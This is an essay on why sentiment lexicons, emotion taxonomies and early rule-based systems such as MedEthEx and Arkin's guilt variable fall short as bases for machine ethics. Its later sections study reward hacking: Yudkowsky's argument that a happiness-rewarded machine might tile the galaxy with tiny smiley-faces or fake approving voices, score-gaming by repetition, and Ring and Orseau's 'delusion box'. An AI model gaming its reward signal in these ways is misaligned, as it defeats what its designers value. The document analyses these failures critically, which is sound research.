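# Why word lists and emotion categories fell short as a basis for machine ethics

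## What word lists and emotion categories are, and how they score text

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that make moral judgments, or at least respect them. It is about what the machines themselves do, whereas the older field of computer ethics studies what people do with computers. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) began their case for the field with driverless trains, then described a problem Allen had with a payment card. Allen had driven from Texas to California and tried to buy fuel near the Pacific coast, but the card company's computer had flagged the account as suspicious because there was no trail of purchases across the country. A phone call resolved the problem. They then asked how anyone would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

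An engineer can judge a chess program by counting its wins and a robotic vacuum cleaner by looking at the floor. For moral behavior, Allen and colleagues wrote, there is "no clear task specification", and people disagree about what one would contain. A program still needs something it can calculate. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson treat machine ethics as possible only if ethical decision-making is computable, at least to some degree. Jeremy Bentham described moral choice as arithmetic on pleasures and pains in the eighteenth century, but no instrument can supply the numbers by measuring how good an act is.

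Researchers had text, along with lists that attached labels or numbers to words. Some researchers used the tone of the words to judge whether the act described was good. They tried lists of good and bad words, measures of how positive a text sounds (its sentiment), named emotions and, later, toxicity scores, which estimate roughly how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. Each of these is a value proxy, a measurable signal used in place of what people actually value.

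### The word lists

A lexicon is a list of words, each with a category ("anger", "positive") or a numerical value. The oldest one still in wide use is the General Inquirer, which the social scientist Philip Stone and colleagues published in 1966 as a tool for analyzing the content of messages. Mohammad and Turney's *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013) reports that the General Inquirer has 11,788 words under 182 category tags. Only some of those tags concern tone. Hutto and Gilbert's *VADER* (2014), which introduced a sentiment program of the same name for social media, reports that 1,915 of the words are labeled Positive and 2,291 Negative.

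Psychologists tend to use LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which mostly reports percentages. According to the LIWC guide, a score of 4.20 for positive emotion means that 4.20 percent of the words in a blog were positive emotion words. The version that Hutto and Gilbert examined had 406 positive emotion words and 499 negative ones. It gave every word the same weight, so "exceptional" food and "okay" food scored the same.

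Two later lexicons grew out of WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set for each meaning. For *WordNet-Affect* (2004), Strapparava and Valitutti collected 1,903 terms for mental states by hand, matched them to WordNet's sets, and then followed WordNet's links to opposites, similar words and derived words until they had 2,874 sets containing 4,787 words. Their labels separate emotions from moods, traits, attitudes and physical states. Esuli and Sebastiani's *SENTIWORDNET* (2006) covers all of WordNet and gives every set three scores, positive, negative and objective, which add up to 1. "Estimable" in the sense of "deserving respect" gets 0.75 positive and 0.25 objective; in the sense of "possible to estimate" it is wholly objective. The scores came from eight programs, trained on the dictionary definitions, that each labeled every set as positive, negative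 or objective. Each score is the share of programs that gave the set that label. Hutto and Gilbert found the resulting scores very noisy.

The NRC Emotion Lexicon, by contrast, was crowdsourced from paid online workers. Its final version has about 14,000 words, and *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, describes each entry as ten yes-or-no marks for eight emotions plus positive and negative. The workers judged particular senses of a word, but the word-level list merges them, so each word carries the emotions of all its meanings. Similar lists include Akira Nakamura's dictionary of Japanese emotion expressions and the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which uses moral categories.

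Unlike that last dictionary, the other lists were built to study messages, diagnose moods or find out what customers thought of a product. In *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* (2020), Mohammad calls the contents of these lexicons word–emotion *associations*. The term is exact, because an entry records which emotions a word tends to go with, not whether the thing the word names is right or wrong.

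### The emotion sets

Labeling words with emotions requires a fixed set of emotions, called an emotion taxonomy. Psychologists have proposed several. Paul Ekman argued for six basic emotions: joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Robert Plutchik added trust and anticipation and arranged the eight in a wheel of opposing pairs, with joy facing sadness, anger facing fear, trust facing disgust, and anticipation facing surprise.

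The NRC lexicon uses Plutchik's eight emotions, though Mohammad and Turney don't claim that these are more fundamental than others. They used a small set because labeling words with hundreds of emotions would have cost too much and tired the workers. They chose Plutchik's because it had research behind it and, unlike Ekman's, was not mostly negative. Later programs inherited these categories as "the emotions", even though they were chosen partly for these practical reasons.

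In *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), Ortony, Clore and Collins proposed a third scheme, which sorts emotions by whether a person is reacting to an event, somebody's responsibility for an event, or an object, rather than by faces or bodily feelings. They meant computers to be able to use the scheme, and Clark Elliott's Affective Reasoner (1992) did, with 26 emotion categories and rules linking each to the conditions that cause it. Of the three taxonomies, Ortony, Clore and Collins's comes closest to ethics, because reproach and admiration depend on who did the thing. It is also the hardest to apply with a word list, because a program has to work out who acted and who suffered before it can apply the category "reproach".

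### The basic score

Write v(w) for the value that a lexicon gives to the word w, and let v(w) be 0 if the word is not on the list. The basic score of a text of n words is then the sum of the values divided by the number of words:

score = [v(w₁) + v(w₂) + … + v(wₙ)] / n

With invented values of +2 for "kind", +1 for "calmed", −2 for "frightened" and 0 for every other word, the sentence "The kind nurse calmed the frightened child" has a total of +1. Dividing by its seven words gives a score of 1/7, or about 0.14, which is mildly positive and seems fair.

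Real programs calculate the score in different ways. *Twitter Sentiment Analysis* (2015) divides by the number of words that carry sentiment, which here would give 1/3. SO-CAL, a calculator with hand-ranked word values from −5 to +5, adds up the values without dividing, which would give 1. If its lists held these same three words, LIWC would report two percentages, 28.6 positive and 14.3 negative. The score also depends on the lexicon. For "This device is perfect but noisy", *A review of sentiment computation methods with R packages* (2019) reports a score of 2 with one lexicon, where "perfect" is worth +3 and "noisy" −1, and a score of 0 with another, where they are worth +1 and −1. Neither result is an error, so the same sentence can count as favorable or neutral depending on the lexicon.

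### Why word order drops out

Now take two sentences made of the same five words.

*The rescuer stopped the killer.*

*The killer stopped the rescuer.*

If a word list gives "rescuer" +2, "killer" −3 and every other word 0, both sentences sum to −1 and score −0.2, although most readers would be glad of the first event and appalled by the second.

Assigning better values to the words cannot fix this. The order of the terms does not affect a sum, and n has not changed, so the two scores are equal whatever values the words have. The same is true of LIWC's percentages, counts of fear words and joy words, and any other formula whose only input is which words occur and how often. Computational linguists call that input a bag of words, and *Understanding Negations in Information Processing* (2017) notes that methods built on it tend to ignore word order and context.

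This limits how accurate such a method can be. Suppose a test consists entirely of pairs like the one above, in which one sentence describes a right act and the other a wrong one. A bag-of-words method must give both sentences in a pair the same verdict. If it has to answer "right" or "wrong" every time, it scores exactly 50 percent, the same as the expected score from random guessing.

Laffal's *Total or Selected Content Analysis* acknowledged as early as 1969 that its program, which sorted 20,000 root words into 116 categories, took no account of grammar. The program might find that aggression was a major theme of a text, but it "will not show who is aggressing against whom". That limit was acceptable for Laffal's purpose, which was to compare what different speakers tend to talk about. It is also acceptable in product reviews, where the writer is nearly always the one judging and the product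 the thing judged. Moral judgment, however, usually depends mostly on who did what to whom.

### What negation rules repair

The best-known failure of plain word counting is "not". In one of the lexicons that *A review of sentiment computation methods with R packages* compares, "This device is not perfect" scores 1, exactly as if the "not" were missing. Programmers have long had remedies. As *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) describes it, SO-CAL searches the neighborhood of each listed word for an expression such as "never", "nobody" or "without", and on finding one it shifts the word's value toward the opposite pole. (A shift makes more sense than a full reversal, since a device that is not perfect may still be quite good.)

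VADER's rules are more detailed. The program checks the three words before each sentiment word for negation, which Hutto and Gilbert say catches nearly 90 percent of the cases where negation flips the meaning. It also halves the weight of sentiment words before a "but" and raises the weight of those after it by half. Hutto and Gilbert's example is "The food here is great, but the service is horrible". VADER's lexicon scores "great" at 3.1 and "horrible" at −2.5, so a plain sum gives +0.6, which is slightly positive. With the "but" rule, the sum is 1.55 − 3.75, or −2.2, which is much closer to how people read the sentence.

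These rules take word order into account, but only around a short list of signal words. In "Nobody who was there that night thinks the guard was brave", the negation falls well outside a three-word window. In "The guard prevented a murder", an ordinary verb, "prevented", reverses the meaning, and unless it is on the list, "murder" lowers the sentence's score. The sentences about the killer and the rescuer contain no signal words, so no rule applies and their scores stay equal.

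Hutto and Gilbert added all of their rules to every lexicon and learned model they tested. On the task the rules were written for, this raised the correlation with human ratings by 5.2 percent on average. The gain is useful but rather small, which suggests that in tweets and reviews the words alone account for most of the agreement with human ratings. This helps explain why people kept using word lists.

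### From a score to a decision

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category or gives it a score. To categorize a text by its score, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as belonging to the category. VADER scores texts from −1 to 1 and calls them positive above +0.05 and negative below −0.05. A blocklist, which rejects any text containing a listed word, is the limiting case because every listed word counts 1 and a total of 1 is enough for rejection.

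Many classifiers today learn from labeled examples instead of using a word list, but people grade them the same way as the older word-list classifiers. For example, a filter might check 1,000 comments, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag, here 80 out of 120, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of items deserving a flag that got one, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Many papers combine the two into their harmonic mean, called F1, which here is 0.73. Accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare. This filter classifies 940 of 1,000 comments correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would still get 900 right.

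Moving the threshold usually improves one measure and worsens the other. With a higher threshold, the filter might flag only 60 comments, 55 of them harmful. Precision would rise to 92 percent, but recall would fall to 55 percent. Which threshold is better depends on whether missing a threat does more harm than silencing a harmless remark, which can't be determined from the classifier itself.

Neither measure shows whom the mistakes affect. Suppose 100 of the 900 harmless comments come from speakers of one dialect, and 20 of the 40 wrong flags are on their comments. Then 20 percent of their harmless comments are wrongly flagged, compared with 2.5 percent of everyone else's, but the table above stays the same.

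### Four questions for any such signal

Lexicon scores can agree closely with human judgments of sentiment. VADER's scores for tweets correlated at 0.881 with the average of 20 human raters, about as well as a single rater's did (0.888). In sorting tweets into positive, neutral and negative, it reached an F1 of 0.96, against 0.84 for individual people. But the raters were judging how positive a tweet sounded, and agreement on that is no evidence of agreement about right and wrong. Some of the consensus in a lexicon also comes from how the raters were questioned. Hutto and Gilbert got ratings of single words that varied less by asking for the value that "most other people" would choose, and Mohammad and Turney got markedly more agreement by asking whether a word is associated with an emotion than by asking whether it evokes one.

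The simplest ways to test whether a word-list score is still right in context are to swap who does what to whom and to put a negation far from the word it negates. Other tests use quotation, irony and words with several senses. For example, a "catch" is bad news in a contract but neutral at a fish market. Mohammad and Turney themselves warned that the emotion of a sentence is not simply the sum of the emotions of its words.

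Finding out who is affected by a scoring method's errors requires separate error counts for each group of speakers and each group that people speak about. Overall precision and recall figures don't include these counts.

A system trained to raise its score can do so by repeating a single word. An average can never exceed its largest term, so the highest possible score comes from repeating the highest-valued word in the lexicon. With VADER's word values in the basic formula, "great" typed a hundred times scores 3.1, while "The food here is great" scores 0.62. This problem doesn't arise when measuring existing reviews, because reviewers don't write that way, but rewarding a program for its score encourages it.

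## Early rule systems: coded duties and a guilt variable

A word list assigns numbers to a text without anyone judging the case the text describes. In the first programs that computed moral verdicts, a person judged the case and entered the judgments as numbers, which the program then combined. Much of this work came from a small circle of philosophers and computer scientists. AAAI (2005), the American association for AI research, published nineteen papers from its autumn symposium on machine ethics. Their subjects included a utilitarian robot, Asimov's laws and the use of formal logic to make robots ethical. Two of the symposium's chairs, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, had already built a program of their own.

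### Jeremy

The Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, lists that program, Jeremy, under 2004. It implements the theory of Jeremy Bentham, on which the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain the arithmetic. For each possible action, the user names each person affected and picks one of five amounts, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", which the program converts to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2. The user also picks a likelihood (very, somewhat or not very likely), which becomes 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program then calculates

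net pleasure of an action = sum, over everyone affected, of amount × likelihood

and displays the action with the highest total. In a fuller version of the formula, the Andersons also multiply by duration, so that a week of pain counts for more than an afternoon of it.

Suppose five office workers want to read a colleague's diary aloud. The owner would very likely be very displeased, which gives −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. Each of the five is somewhat likely to be somewhat pleased, which gives 5 × 1 × 0.5 = +2.5. Reading the diary scores +0.9 and leaving it alone scores 0, so Jeremy recommends reading it.

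Anderson and colleagues acknowledged this problem, writing that most ethicists reject the theory because it lets a large enough total override one person's rights. Their example was killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. They defended the program on the narrower ground that a machine could follow Bentham at least as well as people do, because it computes the sum exactly, doesn't favor friends and can consider every available action. The machine would need "the same data that human beings would need", which Jeremy got from its user.

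### From Ross's duties to MedEthEx

The Andersons' next program, W.D., replaced the single sum with the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of seven duties: keeping promises, making amends, returning favors, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning that it binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case. The user rated how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, and the program multiplied each rating by that duty's weight and added up the results.

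Ross never explained how to decide when duties conflict, beyond consulting one's intuition. Anderson and colleagues thought this let people rationalize whatever they felt like doing. They built MedEthEx, a program for advising health workers, to learn the missing rule from examples. They limited it to dilemmas in which a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The duties at stake are nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

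In one of their cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to be fatal. The patient's reason is a long-standing religious belief. These are the values that Anderson and colleagues assigned:

| | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

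Accepting the patient's decision scores −2 for harm because the patient will probably die, and +2 for autonomy because the decision is fully the patient's own. Their verdict is that the health worker should accept it, but a plain sum of the differences gives −5, which favors trying again.

Changing the weights can't fix this, as a second case shows. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give a few more months, relatively free of pain, because the patient believes, against clear evidence, that the cancer is gone. Anderson and colleagues judge that the health worker should try again, and the differences in favor of trying again are +2, +2 and −2. Call the weights of the three duties h, b and a. The cancer case requires h + b to be greater than a. The antibiotic case requires 3a to be greater than 4(h + b), so a must be greater than h + b. No positive weights satisfy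 both requirements. The two cases therefore prove Anderson and colleagues' statement that linear weights were not expressive enough for their purpose.

They turned instead to inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases. The program learned from four of them, plus the same four with the actions swapped as negative examples. The result was a list of conditions on the differences between two actions, and the first action is preferable if any one of them holds:

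- autonomy is at least 3;
- nonmaleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- nonmaleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
- beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

Under the rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any avoidable harm or forgo a large benefit. A doctor can read this rule and argue with it. It also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases, though this is a modest test because the answers came from the published judgments of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist.

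Changing one number by a single point can reverse the verdict. Suppose the health worker suspects that the religious patient is giving in to family pressure, and enters +1 for autonomy instead of +2. The differences in favor of trying again become +4, +4 and −2, which meets the condition on nonmaleficence and autonomy, so the verdict changes to trying again. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is free enough from outside pressure, pain, the effects of drugs and irrational fear. The user has to judge all of this before entering a value for autonomy.

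### SIROCCO, which gave no verdict

Bruce McLaren, another contributor to the symposium, doubted that a program should decide at all. McLaren's first system, Truth-Teller, compared two cases in which someone had to choose whether to tell the truth, and listed the reasons that applied to both or more strongly to one. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that the second, SIROCCO, matches a new engineering problem to principles in the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics and leaves the moral judgment to its user. SIROCCO also retrieves earlier cases that may be relevant. McLaren considered ethical problems too ill-defined to solve by deduction.

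McLaren's evaluation therefore measured whether SIROCCO retrieved the principles and past cases that bear on a problem. The program found relevant cases, but it did worse than an ethics review board given the same task. Each case also still had to be put into a formal notation before the program could compare it with anything.

### The guilt variable

Ronald Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked on armed robots that choose their own targets, with funding from the US Army Research Office. It first built an "ethical governor", a module that checks each proposed attack against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), people generally credit the governor as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning, although Jeremy is about five years older. In one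 simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a zone where it was allowed to fire. The governor blocked the attack under a rule against firing near cultural landmarks, because its data classed the cemetery as one.

In *An ethical adaptor* (2009), Arkin and Patrick Ulam then added a second module for attacks that turn out worse than expected. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) gives the details. Arkin and colleagues chose guilt from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's list of moral emotions, which also includes shame, compassion and gratitude, because guilt concerns a particular act and can change what a person does next. In the robot, guilt is only the name of a number, and the researchers state that the machine feels nothing.

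Before firing, the robot estimates the casualties among noncombatants and friendly forces and the damage to civilian buildings. Afterwards it compares the estimates with what its sensors and people on the ground report. Guilt rises if, for any kind of damage i,

actual damageᵢ − estimated damageᵢ > toleranceᵢ

Criticism from a human operator can raise it too. The size of the increase comes from a formula adapted from a psychological model of guilt:

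new guilt = old guilt + a × (β − θ)

Here β is a weighted sum of the damage plus a term from the operator, θ is a threshold fixed for each robot at the start of the mission, and a is a scaling factor that is 1 for low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Total guilt never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it. Each class of weapon has its own threshold, lower for more destructive weapons, and the robot can no longer use a class once guilt passes that threshold. If guilt reaches an overall maximum, the robot loses every weapon and can only do work such as reconnaissance until an operator intervenes or people review the mission.

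The published simulation sets the maximum at 100. An unmanned helicopter with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun attacks an enemy unit with a bomb, having predicted no civilian harm. Ground forces then find two dead noncombatants, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. With medium military necessity, the sum is as follows:

| Damage | Amount | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
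| Friendly casualties | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target justified | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Building damage beyond what the target justified | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The 1s in the last two rows stand for an underestimate of one grade. Multiplying the total of 77 by 0.75 gives 57.75, which is past the threshold for bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again causes more noncombatant casualties than it had estimated. It reaches the maximum and loses the rest of its weapons.

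The simulation showed that the rule runs and removes weapons in the intended order. It couldn't show that such a robot would kill fewer civilians, because the designers had made up every value in it. Arkin and colleagues call the weights arbitrary and the exercise a proof of concept. Even as placeholders, though, the weights imply a moral position. The two deaths themselves add 2 of the 77 points, and the other 75 are for exceeding what the target was thought to justify. In a mission of high military necessity, the same bomb would have added 38.5 points instead of 57.75.

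Arkin and colleagues reply that simulation or machine learning could supply better values later, and that the robot can only become less destructive when its predictions fail. They argue that having such a mechanism is "better than not having provided such a mechanism at all". This is a reasonable defense of an automatic brake, but a weaker defense of calling the number guilt, since guilt is supposed to make someone reconsider the act. The design included a review after the mission that could turn mistakes into new prohibitions, but the laboratory had not built it, so when the helicopter lost its bombs, the system did not work out why the estimate was wrong.

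Compassion was also missing because there was no usable model of it, though Arkin and colleagues argued that the laws of war already contain a good deal of it. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to add compassion and empathy to robots that care for children and old people. Moral emotions were still part of the program a decade later, when *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) described a project on robots whose ethical theories conflict.

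### Who supplied the numbers

An advantage of these systems was that the same inputs always produced the same verdict, and a user could find out the reason for it. MedEthEx can show the condition that decided a case, and the governor reports which prohibition stopped an attack. The systems could also handle the two sentences about the killer and the rescuer, which every bag-of-words method scores the same. A person entering the two events into Jeremy, for example, would give them different numbers.

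But then the person, not the program, has told the two events apart. The same is true of the harder cases. In another of MedEthEx's training examples, a patient refuses safe surgery to remove a large growth from the face. The doctor is convinced that depression is causing the refusal, and this conviction sets the patient's autonomy at +1. The rule then needs only a few comparisons of whole numbers to reach its answer. Similarly, someone had to decide that a cemetery is a cultural landmark before the governor could protect the funeral.

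Anderson and colleagues replied that getting the facts is a problem for all of AI, and that an advisory program can ask its user for them. MedEthEx's interface asks questions written with the help of ethicists and converts the answers into duty values. This works well for facts such as whether an infection is likely to be fatal, but less well for whether a belief is the patient's own or a product of fear, because answering that question is already a moral judgment.

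In some settings, people need to do the translation only once. The Andersons reused MedEthEx's rule in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine and decides when a refusal is serious enough to report. For each medicine, a doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to occur, and the greatest good that taking it could do and how many hours it would take for that good to be lost. The system can then handle every reminder by itself.

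Outside such settings, a machine has to recognize what matters in a situation that nobody has described to it. Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos called this a "Moral Frame Problem" in *Towards Moral Machines*, a published discussion with Michael and Susan Anderson (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Susan Anderson replied that machines will work in particular domains, each with a limited number of morally relevant features, and that a machine which applies its principle to everything it does never has to ask whether ethics is involved. Michael Anderson added that people also have finite capacities, make mistakes and learn from them. Susan Anderson's reply is convincing for a medicine reminder, but it requires someone to list the domain's relevant features beforehand. Michael Anderson also doubted that anyone could guarantee ethical behavior from the main alternative, deep learning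 systems trained on unvetted data.

MedEthEx needs six numbers for each choice between two actions, and Ross's full list of seven duties would need fourteen. With three duties there are 9³, or 729, possible sets of differences between the actions, and with seven there are 9⁷, or about 4.8 million. A learned rule covers many of these sets at once, but the experts' agreement on the examples limits how good the rule can be, and someone still has to rate each new situation.

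A household robot would face situations all day with no ethicist there to rate them. But people had already described many everyday acts on web pages, and often said how they felt about them. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed at the 2005 symposium that a machine could search those pages and count the words around each mention of an act. This text cost almost nothing to collect, and researchers could already use word lists to turn it into numbers.

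## Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness

Rzepka and Araki wanted machines to learn from what people write about acts. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had earlier proposed that machines learn from people's faces and voices, so that nobody would have to describe or rate a situation. Hibbard's short magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) was about machines far more intelligent than people, which he expected within about a hundred years.

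### The 2001 design

Hibbard began with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey. Laws are ambiguous and take judgment to apply, and Hibbard worried that a machine might search them for loopholes like a brilliant lawyer. Hibbard proposed designing the machine's rewards instead. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number (the reward) after its actions and gradually comes to favor actions that bring more of it. Hibbard's machines would be rewarded for human happiness, much as animals are rewarded by eating and avoiding pain.

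In Hibbard's design, engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. They then build this recognizer into a much more capable machine as the fixed source of its reward. The reward rises when people are happy and falls when they are unhappy. The capable machine also learns to predict future happiness, so it can choose an act that will make people happier years later. Jeremy's user had to type in how pleased or displeased each person would be, whereas this machine would infer this by observing people. However, it would observe expressions of happiness rather than happiness itself, so the recognizer's output is a value proxy.

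Hibbard anticipated some of the dangers. Rewarding a machine for average happiness might reward it for the deaths of unhappy people, so he recommended modeling it on the love of a mother, who values each child and attends most to the one in need. He also wanted the machine to have no values in its own interest. He thought voters would support laws requiring such designs, much as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

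### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, attacked the idea on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that a drug that made everyone look blissful would satisfy such a recognizer, and so would quintillions of tiny mannequins. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) replaced the mannequins with the better-known "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces", which the machine might use to fill the galaxy.

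A picture carries no label of its own, so people supply the labels, and a learning program has to find a rule that reproduces them. Usually many rules do. If images have four pixels, each black or white, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible images and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. If people label ten of the images, each of the other six can still be sorted either way, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit every label. Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* used images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2 to the power of 65,536 such images, and no set of examples that people could label would cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

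The program therefore needs some built-in tendency to prefer certain rules over others, and that tendency may not match what its designers intended. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an old, possibly untrue story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified 100 new photographs without a mistake. But in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

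Something similar could happen with smiles. Suppose the training set contrasts smiling people with frowns, cats, boats and cars. The rules "a living person who is smiling" and "anything shaped like a smiling face" would classify every example the same way. They would classify a molecular smiley-face differently, but nobody can put one in the training set because nobody can make one yet.

The disagreement makes no difference while the machine is weak, because it can then get smiles only by pleasing people. It behaves well under either rule and passes its tests. Once it can build things atom by atom, a machine that learned the broader rule can get reward far more easily by making tiny smiling faces than by making people content. Its makers would presumably frown, but Yudkowsky pointed out in an email of June 6, 2006, that by then a vast number of tiny smiles would outweigh the frowns.

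Yudkowsky also argued that a flawless definition of a smile would not be enough, because a superintelligent machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then copy the faces. The recognizer would identify these smiles correctly, but the designers would have made the mistake of rewarding smiles when they cared about the happiness that smiles usually accompany.

### Hibbard's replies

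Hibbard (2003) answered the mannequin objection by saying that an intelligent machine would use a model of the world to predict long-term effects. The model would link happiness to family life, food, shelter, freedom and friends, and unhappiness to loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. A baby's simple responses to warmth, milk and smiles grow into love for its mother. Hibbard also described enjoying the happy sound of a wife's voice without ever being tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

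Hibbard responded more sharply to the 2006 draft, complaining in an email of June 5 that Yudkowsky had assumed a "poor implementation" of his idea. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers would be able to build recognizers that were more accurate than people and would not be fooled by tiny pictures. Hibbard had also never proposed using neural networks like the army's. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the smiley-face story contradicts itself, since it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

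Hibbard also objected that the criticism was out of date, because a 2004 paper had replaced the fixed recognizer with one that never stops learning. One set of processes learns to recognize people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with it. Another set learns how to act, and is rewarded for the happiness that the first set currently recognizes. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) made long-term life satisfaction the goal instead of immediate pleasure, which was meant to address the problem of the drug.

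On June 7, 2006, Hibbard repudiated hard-wired recognition and challenged Yudkowsky to find a failure in the strongest version of the proposal. In that version, the machine would recognize people and their emotions as accurately as any human and keep relearning how to do so. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people. It would combine people's happiness using a method, such as averaging, that didn't reward simply increasing their number, and it would give unhappiness extra weight. It would also model what makes each person happy in the long run and how people affect one another.

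Some of these conditions prevent particular failures. If reward is a sum, and the recognizer gives a figurine a thousandth of the score of a smiling person, the machine still earns more from figurines once it can make a million of them with the resources it would take to cheer up one person. Averaging removes the incentive to mass-produce low-scoring figurines, but the machine can still raise its reward by replacing whatever scores low with whatever scores highest, just as typing "great" a hundred times gets a higher average word score than any honest review. The outcome then depends on what the recognizer counts as a person.

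### Recognizing a difference and rewarding it

Much of the dispute came from confusing the question of whether a machine could tell a smile from a picture of a smile with the question of whether its reward would depend on the difference.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky did not really disagree about whether a machine could tell a human smile from a figurine. In an email of June 12, 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence, or even an ordinary neural network, could trivially do so, since the two are different patterns of pixels. But a machine can represent a difference in its model of the world without its reward depending on that difference. Its model might correctly describe a figurine as a few thousand atoms with no feelings, while the recognizer that sets its reward scores the same figurine as a smile. Such a machine would use all its intelligence to make figurines. This answers Hibbard's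 charge of contradiction. Yudkowsky added that if the army had wanted a weather detector, a network that learned to find tanks instead would have seemed stupid.

In his best reply, on June 15, Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize as accurately as any human". He argued that a machine could learn to do this because people agree almost unanimously on what a human being is. A machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to draw the line where they do, and they don't count a molecular smiley-face as human.

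Yudkowsky had already objected to this on June 12, arguing that agreement is also a signal and that a machine could get plenty of it from tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" Ruling out the speakers requires a reward that already depends on whether a real person is agreeing, but the agreement was supposed to teach the machine that distinction.

Yudkowsky was right that intelligence alone does not settle what a machine is rewarded for, but his argument doesn't show that the machine would end up pursuing smiley-faces in particular. Engineers could add dolls, drawings and emoticons to the training set as negative examples, which would eliminate every rule that accepts them. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can list all the borderline cases beforehand, least of all those that only a superintelligence could create. Neither he nor Hibbard had a system to test this on, though years later a language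 model trained to produce positive-sounding text began steering its stories toward wedding parties.

### What Hibbard proposed in 2012

Hibbard's next designs responded to a related problem. The AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets a machine alter its own observations. For Hibbard's 2001 machine, that could be a screen in front of its cameras showing happy crowds. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reproduces their argument that a reward-seeking machine would use the box. Let p be the machine's estimate of the probability that such a box exists, and r the average reward it expects without one, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is then worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most

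r × p + (1 − p)

The box is therefore the better choice whenever p is greater than 1/(2 − r). For a machine that expects 0.8 without the box, this threshold is about 0.83, and exploring the world can bring p close to 1.

Hibbard's remedy was to calculate utility (the number the machine maximizes) from the machine's learned model of the world instead of from its observations. The model allows for many possible histories z of things the machine cannot see directly. If h is the record of its actions and observations, then

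utility of h = sum, over all z, of (probability of z given h) × (utility of h and z together)

In one of Hibbard's examples, the machine can watch a switch that keeps its position for four time steps and then moves to a random one. The machine scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the position. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4, or 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it no longer gains by deluding itself.

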